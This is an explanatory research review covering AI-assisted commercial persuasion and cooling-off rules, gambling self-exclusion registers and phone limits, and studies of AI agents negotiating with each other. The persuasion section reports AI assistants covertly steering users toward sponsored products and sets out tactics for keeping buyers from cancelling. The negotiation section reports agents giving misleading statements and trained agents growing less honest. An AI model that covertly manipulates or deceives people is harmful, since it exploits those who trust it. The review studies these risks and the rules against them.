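People can change their political attitudes without giving anything up. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a choice with more at stake, in which 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

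| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI did so after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

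The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. The warning and labels helped people recognize the sponsored books. Fewer people chose those books, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment also included something close to a cooling-off decision. Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and 30% to 39% kept it, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups where the AI had tried to persuade people, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept it still did.

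This second choice was easier than a real cancellation, because the researchers explained the manipulation and offered everyone the alternative. But it came right after the first choice, so the AI's influence had little time to fade. People could also swap the book only for cash, though some might have preferred a different book.

### How a skilled persuader adapts

A persuader who knows about the waiting period can return before it ends. If a conversation moves a buyer by 10 points and the effect has fallen to 6 by the thirteenth day, another conversation may restore it just before he would have cancelled. A second visit to every customer would be expensive for a human salesperson, but an AI system can send each buyer a friendly message for almost nothing. A rule against sales contact during the waiting period would help, but the seller must still be able to answer questions about delivery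 or a fault.

The persuader can also choose transactions that the law leaves out, much as New York's parties began paying people to stay home once they couldn't buy votes. In Europe, for example, a customer can immediately lose the right to withdraw from a digital purchase if he asks for immediate access and acknowledges that this ends the right. A persuasive assistant may easily get him to do both by offering to start the download now.

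The persuader can also discourage people from cancelling without hiding the cancel button. A free gift that the buyer must return, or a discount that will not be available again, makes cancelling feel like a loss. People usually dislike losing something more than they like gaining something of equal value.

Finally, a persuader who predicts well can press only the buyers who are unlikely to cancel. Suppose the saleswoman meets two equally common kinds of buyer. If she presses them into buying, 60% of one kind and 10% of the other will cancel. If she presses everyone, 35% cancel and she loses $50 per 100 homes. If she can tell the two kinds apart, she presses only the second and gains $350 per 100 homes. The buyers who cancel readily therefore protect the others only when she can't tell them apart, because they make it unprofitable to press everyone.

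### Banning the tactics

Lawmakers can also forbid manipulative selling, so that less depends on what the buyer does afterward. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would do this across the EU. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The act would also list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases.

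A proposed EU law would ban practices such as falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The proposal also includes an off switch for subscriptions (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

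To prevent evasion, Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban any conduct that undermines the new digital rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), who point this out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the act would protect consumers well in dealings with AI agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy advisor at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the plan but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

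A ban on manipulative design is easier to enforce against a visible feature, such as a false countdown clock, than against a conversation. The AI persuaders in these experiments succeeded largely by giving people many relevant-sounding facts, which a helpful assistant also does. To tell the two apart, an inspector may need to check the facts and find out whether a sponsor told the assistant which product to recommend.

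## Do self-exclusion schemes and blocking tools protect the people who use them?

Unlike a cooling-off period, which lets a buyer reconsider, self-exclusion takes a later decision away from the person who signs up. A gambler who joins a national register, for example, asks every licensed online betting company to refuse his bets for months or years. Most people who answer surveys about these registers say they now gamble less, but the surveys have no comparison group. An experiment with phones provides better evidence. Limits that people set for themselves cut their use of tempting apps by 16%.

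### Binding oneself against a later self

The seller has to know about the house buyer's bet, because it is meant to change what she does. A gambler who locks himself out of betting sites wants to change what he himself does later, so nobody else has to know about the lock or believe in it. The lock only has to hold when he tries to open it, which can be hard to arrange because he knows all his own passwords.

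The gambler also faces an opponent if a company profits from his lapses and can adjust its product to cause them. Suppose a free bet costs a betting company $5, and the company earns $50 from each customer the offer brings back. The offer is profitable if more than one customer in ten returns. A company that can predict who is close to giving in can make the offer to those people on the day it is most likely to work. It has no reason to tempt a gambler who it knows has locked himself out, but it will keep sending offers to one who has told nobody, even though his lock may still hold.

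### Who asks for a limit

Economists call people who foresee their own lapses "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". Suppose a gambler would lose $1,000 if he relapsed in the next six months, and joining a self-exclusion register would mean giving up harmless fun he values at $100. If he thinks he has a 50% chance of relapsing, he expects joining to save him $500 on average, so he joins. If he thinks the chance is 5%, he expects to save only $50, so he doesn't. His real chance could be 50% in both cases, so a voluntary register can miss people who underestimate their risk of relapse.

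The same person may foresee a lapse on one day and not on another. Gamstop (2026), the charity that runs Britain's self-exclusion register, reports that registrations typically fell while England were playing in this summer's World Cup and rose afterward, especially on the next working day. Many users of Australia's register also delayed joining. In a survey commissioned by the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates online betting, only 38% had joined as soon as they heard of the register (*National Self-exclusion Register research*, 2025). Some of those who waited had still wanted to gamble socially, and others had not wanted to stop completely.

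### How the national registers work

Gamstop lets people exclude themselves from all licensed online gambling sites in Britain for between six months and five years. In July 2026, 614,738 people were on its register, and more than half of them had chosen five years.

Australia launched its register, BetStop, in August 2023. It covers online and phone betting with nearly 200 licensed companies, and people can join for anything from three months to life. A betting company must close a registered person's accounts, refuse his bets and stop sending him marketing. By June 30, 2026, 65,430 people had joined and 40,160 exclusions were active, according to ACMA's *BetStop*. About 38% of those who joined had chosen a lifetime ban.

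Joining BetStop is much easier than leaving it. Eccles (2025), in *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, a review for the Australian government, found that more than half of registrations took under five minutes. Someone who wants to leave early has to do the following:

- Stay on the register for at least three months.
- Discuss the decision with a counselor, psychologist or doctor.
- Sign a statutory declaration that he has done so.
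- Wait another seven days.

About 2% of users have left the Register early. In the ACMA survey, 14% had tried to. One user told the researchers, "If it was easy to come off the Register, I would have done it."

People who have been on the register before can skip the three-month minimum. Eccles recommended closing this gap, since repeatedly joining and leaving may be a sign of harm. He also suggested asking for better evidence that the conversation with a professional took place.

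Users can name up to five supporters, whom the register notifies if the user tries to leave early. Users who left early were less likely to have named a supporter. But only about one user in ten has named one, and these users also choose lifetime bans more often (70%, compared with 56% of other users), so they may have been more determined from the start.

### Do people who register gamble less?

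In the ACMA survey, 96% of users said they had stopped or reduced their online and phone betting on sports and racing, and 78% said the register had improved their quality of life. In a 2024 survey of more than 4,600 Gamstop users by the research company Ipsos, three in four no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*.

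The Australian figures come from only 381 people, 3% of the 12,876 the researchers invited. Nearly all the respondents were still on the register, so the survey provides little evidence about people who had left. The respondents may also have been unusually committed, since 24% said they had named a supporter, compared with about 10% on the register as a whole.

People also tend to register when things are going badly, and some would have cut down anyway. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose 100 people join after a heavy loss and 75 have stopped gambling a year later. If 45 of those 75 would have stopped without the register, it helped only 30 of them stop. Ipsos found that people who chose the longest exclusion were more likely to have stopped altogether, but the most determined people may also be the ones who choose it.

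The charity GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) is more recent but has the same weakness. It covers a program that combines Gamstop with blocking software and GamCare's support, and it uses surveys, a group session and the partners' own records to assess how users think their behavior has changed. A stronger test would remind a random half of a large group of gamblers that they could register, then compare the gambling of both halves.

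The surveys give some idea of whether people gamble elsewhere instead. BetStop doesn't cover betting in person, and 16% of the Australian users said they had done more of this since registering. Another 4% said they had started betting in person for the first time.

### Companies that let excluded people back in

A national register depends on every betting company turning away customers it would profit from. ACMA has found many failures:

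- Unibet paid a penalty of A$1,014,120 for not promptly closing the accounts of 954 excluded customers, as ACMA (2025) announced. None of them could bet while excluded, but 45 accounts stayed open for at least 190 days.
- ACMA's *Six wagering providers breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2026) describes companies that let registered people open accounts or bet, or sent them marketing. One of the six, Tabcorp, paid A$112,680.
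- Entain, which owns Ladbrokes and Neds in Australia, committed more than 500 breaches, according to ACMA's *Ladbrokes and Neds breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2026). It opened accounts for registered people and took their bets. One account stayed open for more than a year.

ACMA could not fine Entain under the rules that applied, so it accepted the company's court-enforceable promise to have an independent reviewer examine its systems.

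These cases don't show how often the register fails. By the end of August 2025, nearly 48,000 people had registered and ACMA had received 669 complaints, or about one for every 70 people. Of these complaints, 53% were about still being able to bet. The real number of failures could be much higher, because only 32% to 40% of surveyed users, depending on the type of breach, knew they could complain.

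Many failures come from poor matching. A company sends its customers' details to the register, which checks them against its own records. If someone registered as John and bets as Jon, or has moved house, the two records may not match. Entain had also failed to link several accounts held by the same customer. A gambler who wants to get around the ban can exploit these weaknesses.

The register's fees may make this worse. Each company pays according to how many checks it makes, and several told Eccles that this discourages frequent checking. They proposed charging by market share instead. Eccles kept the fee per check, partly because nobody could measure market share precisely enough, but recommended that the question stay under review.

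Companies can also wait for the exclusion to end. One legally emailed gambling promotions to around 170 customers shortly after they came off the register. Eccles recommended that companies not market to anyone who has ever been on the register unless that person asks. He also wanted former users who open new accounts to start with default limits on deposits and bets.

Some people told the review that warning users their exclusion is about to end could also tempt them back. But after such messages, more than 4,000 users had extended their exclusions, and more than 5,800 had registered again after finishing one. Eccles left the messages in place.

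### Sites outside the register

Unlicensed sites have no duty to check a national self-exclusion register. Some advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract customers, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). Someone searching for a way around their exclusion can therefore find sites that market themselves to excluded gamblers.

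Two estimates of how many people do this differ widely, but they cover different groups and could both be right. Gamstop told gambling companies in a newsletter that 8% of the users in the Ipsos survey had used unlicensed sites. It contrasted this with a study by the group Deal Me Out, in which 67% of 100 people were using such sites to get around Gamstop. Everyone in that study had already used the black market and had experience of addiction. Eight percent of the people now on the register would be about 49,000.

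Banks can close part of this gap because they control the payments. Most British banks offer a gambling block, which stops card payments to any business classified as a gambling company. When a customer switches it off, most banks wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing such payments again. The block fails if a site is misclassified, and a customer has to switch it on separately for every card.

### Limits people set on their phones

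Researchers have tested self-imposed limits on phone use much more rigorously. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song followed 1,933 American adults with Android phones for 12 weeks in 2020. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for about two and a half hours a day.

A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, some could get more after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others could not extend it. Everyone could opt out of the limits permanently, but only about 4% did.

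Limits were optional, but 89% of people set one strict enough to affect their use at some point, and 78% still had one near the end. Daily use of the six kinds of app fell by an average of 22 minutes, or 16%. It was still down by 19 minutes in the last week, so the effect was not just novelty.

Applied strictly to participants' earlier habits, the limits would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because people asked for extra time. About 12 of those 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone. Participants also reported spending around 4 more minutes on other devices, although this increase was only marginally significant.

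Allcott and colleagues separately offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150.

| Period | Reduction in daily use compared with people not offered the money |
|---|---|
| While the payment applied | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

The lasting reduction suggests that using these apps is partly a habit that weakens when people use them less. A temporary exclusion might therefore keep helping people after it ends, although gambling may not follow the same pattern.

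### How well people foresee their own use

Most participants with limits seem to have known they needed them. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and 58% would give up something, whereas a fully naive person would pay nothing to restrict himself. But people without limits still underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps.

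Prompting also affects whether people set limits. Before the experiment, 34% of participants said they were "not at all" interested in limits, but only 11% of those offered limits never set an effective one. Because the offer was randomly assigned, roughly a quarter or more of the people who received it must have set a limit despite having had no interest. The surveys had guided them through setting limits step by step, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have less effect.

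In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes, or 31%, of the average participant's daily use. The amount varies widely, with 22% of participants under 10 minutes and 32% over an hour. These estimates come from a model that accounts for habit formation, so they are less certain than the 22-minute reduction that the experiment measured directly.

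### Blocking mobile internet altogether

Stricter blocking can have larger effects, but fewer people keep it up. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started immediately and the other started two weeks later.

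| Stage | People | Share of those who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to block mobile internet | 467 | 100% |
| Set up the blocking app | 266 | 57% |
| Kept the block on for at least 10 of 14 days | 119 | 25.5% |

Among those who set up the app, 45% kept the block on for long enough. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 78% who kept their phone limits, because Allcott and colleagues counted only people who had installed their app and finished the study.

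In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 in the two weeks after the block ended. Participants also reported better mental health and well-being, and did better on a test of sustained attention. Their attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of aging. The other group did not improve while it waited, but improved similarly once it began blocking.

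Castelo and colleagues included people who broke the block in their main analysis, which makes the result more convincing. But they counted only those who completed all three surveys, about two-thirds of those who had agreed. These people had better mental health to begin with. Participants also knew when they were blocking the internet, which could have affected how they described their mood.

Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of mental health, well-being and attention. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 87.5% of people would improve on at least one measure by chance if each were equally likely to rise or fall and the three were unrelated. The comparison with the waiting group is much better evidence.

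### Who holds the key

The tools differ in how quickly a user can undo them and in who can stop him.

| Tool | How a user gets out | Who controls the lock | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone limit | Overrides it immediately | The user | Everything |
| Limit in Allcott and colleagues' experiment | Changes it from the next day, and in most cases can get extra time sooner | The user, after a delay | Other apps and devices |
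| Bank gambling block | Switches it off and waits, usually 48 or 72 hours | The bank | Other cards and misclassified sites |
| BetStop | Waits at least three months, sees a professional, signs a declaration and waits seven days | The register's operator | Betting in person and unlicensed sites |

A lock probably protects people best when it covers every easy substitute. In the phone experiment, people moved about half the time they saved on the limited apps to other apps on the same phone. Gamblers can do the same if a register misses one of their accounts. BetStop also leaves out online keno, a fast lottery game on which people can spend up to A$1,000 every three minutes with some companies. Eccles recommended adding it as soon as possible.

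A delay before release should help if temptation passes quickly. The experience of the Australian users who gave up trying to leave supports this, but it doesn't show how long the delay needs to be. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how long people had to wait for extra time, which could test this directly, but they left the comparison for a separate paper. A longer delay may also put people off joining. Some betting companies wanted BetStop to offer only lifetime bans, and Eccles rejected the idea partly for this reason. Among Gamstop's younger users, 38% choose the six-month minimum.

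Enforcement should also rest with someone who doesn't profit when the user gives in. Even BetStop only partly meets this condition, because its operator decides when someone may leave the register, but betting companies still have to identify that person and refuse their money. A bank can refuse a payment that the betting company would accept, so a gambler who uses both the register and a bank block has some protection when either fails.

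People who don't foresee their lapses won't ask for a lock, so they need a different approach. Allcott and colleagues suggest regular prompts to set limits, or default limits that users can change or turn off. A 2019 bill in the US Senate proposed a default of 30 minutes a day on social media. Such a default would reach people who would never have set a limit, but users who could turn it off immediately would have little protection when tempted. Requiring a day's wait before a change took effect would preserve the user's choice and make the limit harder to abandon on impulse.

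## How much do AI negotiators gain from greater capability and from knowing the other side?

When two AI agents bargain, the more capable one usually gets better terms. Knowing what the other side wants has helped less reliably, because agents often understand it correctly but fail to use that knowledge.

Being capable, knowing the other side and profiting from that knowledge are separate things. A car dealer's AI agent may reason well in general and also know that a particular buyer cares most about the warranty. To profit from this, it has to trade the warranty for a higher price, but some agents give the warranty away.

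### A market run by Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items on Slack, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone.

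Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees completed a survey about all four markets before learning which one was real and exchanging the goods.

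The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
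| User's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the price differences are about 12% to 13% of that. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees barely noticed the difference. On a fairness scale where 4 was the balanced midpoint, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People with weaker agents may therefore see no reason to look for a defense.

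Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining difference was about $1, which could have been chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Employees chose their own instructions, so this was not a randomized test. It also didn't test commitment, since an agent told to "lowball at first" can still give way later. The result is in some tension with the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues, where the content of the prompts explained most of the variation in prices.

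The price estimates have a weakness too. Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, but it didn't assign trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, better haggling doesn't fully explain its higher prices. In addition, the participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and both models came from the same company.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

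Older models had shown a similar pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, bargaining with itself.

Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers who used GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than the baseline, and sellers who used these models earned 7% to 14% less. The buyers' loss was a small share of the price, but there was little discount to win. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.1% off the list price against itself, and GPT-3.5 averaged about half that, 3.0%. These figures cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so they exclude any losses from failed talks.

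A strong opponent can also get a weak agent to accept a price beyond its own limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. In a third of them, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so they should not have traded. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 was both buyer and seller, it never sold below its minimum.

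A payment system that rejected any price below the minimum would have prevented these losses, even if the other side didn't know about it.

Liang and Xu found that the more capable model took the larger share when both models came from the same company, but not reliably when they came from different companies.

### Knowing the other side without using it

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI buyers and sellers, all using the model Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. In the table, a score of 0 is no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 is its ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

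| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, the seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller is informed, and the buyer's hardly changes.

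The informed sellers usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, often early in the talks. But they tended to grant what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. A seller that gave up its preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as one that didn't.

The first price either side named was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made agents name something they wanted in return before each offer. This didn't make deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

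### When precise knowledge helps

More precise information did help the strongest models in another experiment. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models haggle over a price with a program that followed fixed rules. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could calculate roughly how much an ideal negotiator would earn.

They then gave the models extra information about the program's price limit, its urgency and its bargaining style. Each model played the same negotiations once with the exact probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, and once with the true values. The table shows how much of the gap between a model's normal earnings and the ideal each kind of information closed.

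| Model | Exact probabilities | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 131% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 2% |

Opus 4.7 could exceed 100% because the ideal strategy was an approximation. The strong models gained a lot from the true values and little from the probabilities, while GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A seller that knows a buyer can pay $16,000 can ask for that amount, but a seller that knows the buyer wants a long warranty still has to work out what to demand in return. If this explains the difference, a bargainer is at greater risk from a counterpart that learns its exact limit than from one that learns its preferences.

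### Agents that knew less and got more

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over groceries worth a few dollars. Both sides named a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds. When one side was told the other's exact limit and the other knew only a range for its opponent's, the less informed side took most of the gains.

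| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agents made ambitious opening offers and the informed agents moved toward those offers.

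This apparent support for strategic ignorance is limited because the agents had not chosen to be ignorant. There is also some doubt about which side was uninformed, because one passage in the paper defines the two conditions the opposite way from its tables and examples. If the experiment used that passage's definitions, the informed side took the larger share, as theory predicts.

The informed agents were also fairly dishonest. A GPT-5.2 judge scored them between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means completely helpful. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but the deception doesn't seem to have won the informed side better prices.

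### Training agents to bargain

Training can make an agent much better at taking gains from the other side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for its share of the gains. As a buyer that knew the seller's limit, the trained model lowered the price by about 45% of the total gain available. As a seller that knew the buyer's limit, it raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained agents also became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward.

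When the model trained against itself in both roles, it reached fewer deals, and in some conditions the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the possible total.

Bergemann and colleagues also found a tradeoff between getting a larger share of the gains and reaching more deals. Training Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the models' share but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reversed part of the increase in share.

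The trained buyer got far more out of the same information than the untrained one did, so a weaker party can't count on stronger agents to keep wasting what they know.

### Holding out and giving way

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 was the most successful negotiator. It made extreme opening demands and then made concessions. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. The table gives results for cases where a worthwhile deal was possible.

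| Model and role | Share of gains when they agreed | Agreement rate | Share counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 as seller | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as seller | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| o3 as buyer | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyer | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and won a large share, but it had the lowest agreement rate of the five sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and won the smallest share, yet it also made the fewest deals. But with only five models, other differences between them could explain these patterns.

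Zhang and colleagues show the downside of holding out more clearly, because all their negotiators faced the same program. They also tested simple rules that moved each offer a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward the negotiator's own limit.

| Negotiator | Share when they agreed | Agreement rate | Share counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 99.3% | 69.4% |
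| GLM-5.1 | 72.1% | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.3% | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Rule that moves 30% each time | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| Rule that moves 1% each time | 29.6% | 92.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.3% | 52.2% | 18.9% |

GLM-5.1 got slightly more per deal than Claude Opus 4.6 but lost more deals, so it finished just behind overall. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly and almost always reached agreement, but it gave up much more by compromising than it gained by agreeing so often.

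The rule that moves 1% each time hardly changes its offers, yet it got less than a third of the gains when it reached a deal. It may have opened too modestly, or accepted the program's offers so readily that its own firm offers helped little. Both rules in the table still did better than GPT-4o-mini, so a very weak agent might do better with a crude rule than with its own judgment.

### People and AI agents in the same games

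*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built program. Players traded colored chips in groups of three, as in *Choose Your Agent*. The program kept track of how much the other players might value each color and made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people captured 59% of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. Groups of players run by the purpose-built program captured 74% to 80% across the three versions. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more than they asked for. The program asked for more than it offered, and the other players often refused its proposals.

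The program turned its beliefs about the other players into profitable offers, which Cosentino and colleagues' agents failed to do. But each group contained only one kind of player, so the results don't show who would gain if a person faced GPT-4o or the program.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. Models bargaining with copies of themselves settled at median prices between $225,000 and $228,500, partly because the sellers often revealed their minimum early. Giving one side more time or a better alternative to the deal didn't reliably move the models' prices in its favor.

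In both studies, people bargained only with other people. The persuasion experiments set AI against people, but changing someone's opinion is different from winning better terms from them.

### Firm offers and ignored messages

A competition held in August 2026 comes closest to a test of firmness. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026, *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*) entered an agent that follows fixed rules and never uses a language model. Its opponents included people, language models and the organizers' own programs. When haggling over a price, the agent sometimes held out until the talks were nearly over and then proposed a price that left the opponent almost nothing. This tactic closed the deal in 670 of 738 attempts (91%), and in the median case the agent took 99% of the gains.

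A simple agent can therefore win by making a tough offer late. But Srivastava and Aqlan don't identify the models that accepted, so we can't tell whether the tactic worked against the most capable ones. They also adopted the tactic only after it had succeeded ten times out of ten, and they used it selectively.

A more rigid rule did worse. Srivastava and Aqlan replayed games about dividing a sum of money with a rule that always proposed an even split and refused less than half unless it knew it was the final round. About 20% of the replays ended without a deal, compared with at most 0.15% for their full strategy. But the simulated opponents couldn't learn about the rule and adapt to it, and a commitment is supposed to work by making the other side adapt.

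An exactly equal split did have an advantage in one set of games. Opponents accepted 83% of opening offers that gave them exactly half, while a slightly different strategy that opened at 48% succeeded 61% of the time. This fits Schelling's view that a number is easier to defend when it rests on an obvious principle.

Zhu and colleagues' results with older models offer some evidence about how budget limits affect bargaining. Buyers with the lowest budgets won discounts nearly nine percentage points larger than those with the highest. Part of this gap may exist because a buyer with little money can complete only cheap purchases. But agents with generous budgets also settled too early, and when they revealed a budget above the list price, sellers sometimes asked for the full budget.

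There are also hints that ignoring messages could help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all 13 models took a share about 1 to 6 percentage points smaller when the program's messages gave real clues to its bargaining style than when they gave none. Friendly messages led models to concede too much. An agent that read only the prices might have done better, but nobody tested one. When Liang and Xu banned messages on both sides, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer, for example, rose from 42% to 51%.

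### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives a person or a weaker agent a binding limit that a stronger model can verify, or lets either of them openly refuse the stronger model's messages. A direct test would have a strong model sell cars to people and to weaker agents, and would assign each buyer at random to one of these conditions:

- The buyer bargains freely.
- The buyer claims to have a limit, but nothing enforces it.
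- An outside company enforces the limit, and the seller can check this.
- The company enforces the same limit, but the seller doesn't know about it.
- The buyer sees the seller's prices but none of its messages, and the seller knows this.

In half of the negotiations in each group, the seller would also have records of how the buyer had bargained before. This would separate the effect of the seller's general ability from the effect of knowing this particular buyer.

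The unenforced claim matters because the first price named had a strong effect on Cosentino and colleagues' agents. A buyer who announces a limit of $16,000 might pay less just because he has named a low figure, even if the seller doesn't believe him. Only an additional gain from enforcement would show that the commitment itself works.

The experiment would have to record failed talks as well as prices. Suppose free bargaining gives buyers 40% of the gains and 97% of talks succeed. A commitment that raises their share to 60% benefits them only if more than about 65% of talks still succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the agreement rate from 95% to 90%, each group would need about 435 negotiations, which is easy to arrange with AI agents but expensive with people.

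The test would also need current models. Researchers had tested the newest models named in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by May 2026, and companies have since released more capable ones.
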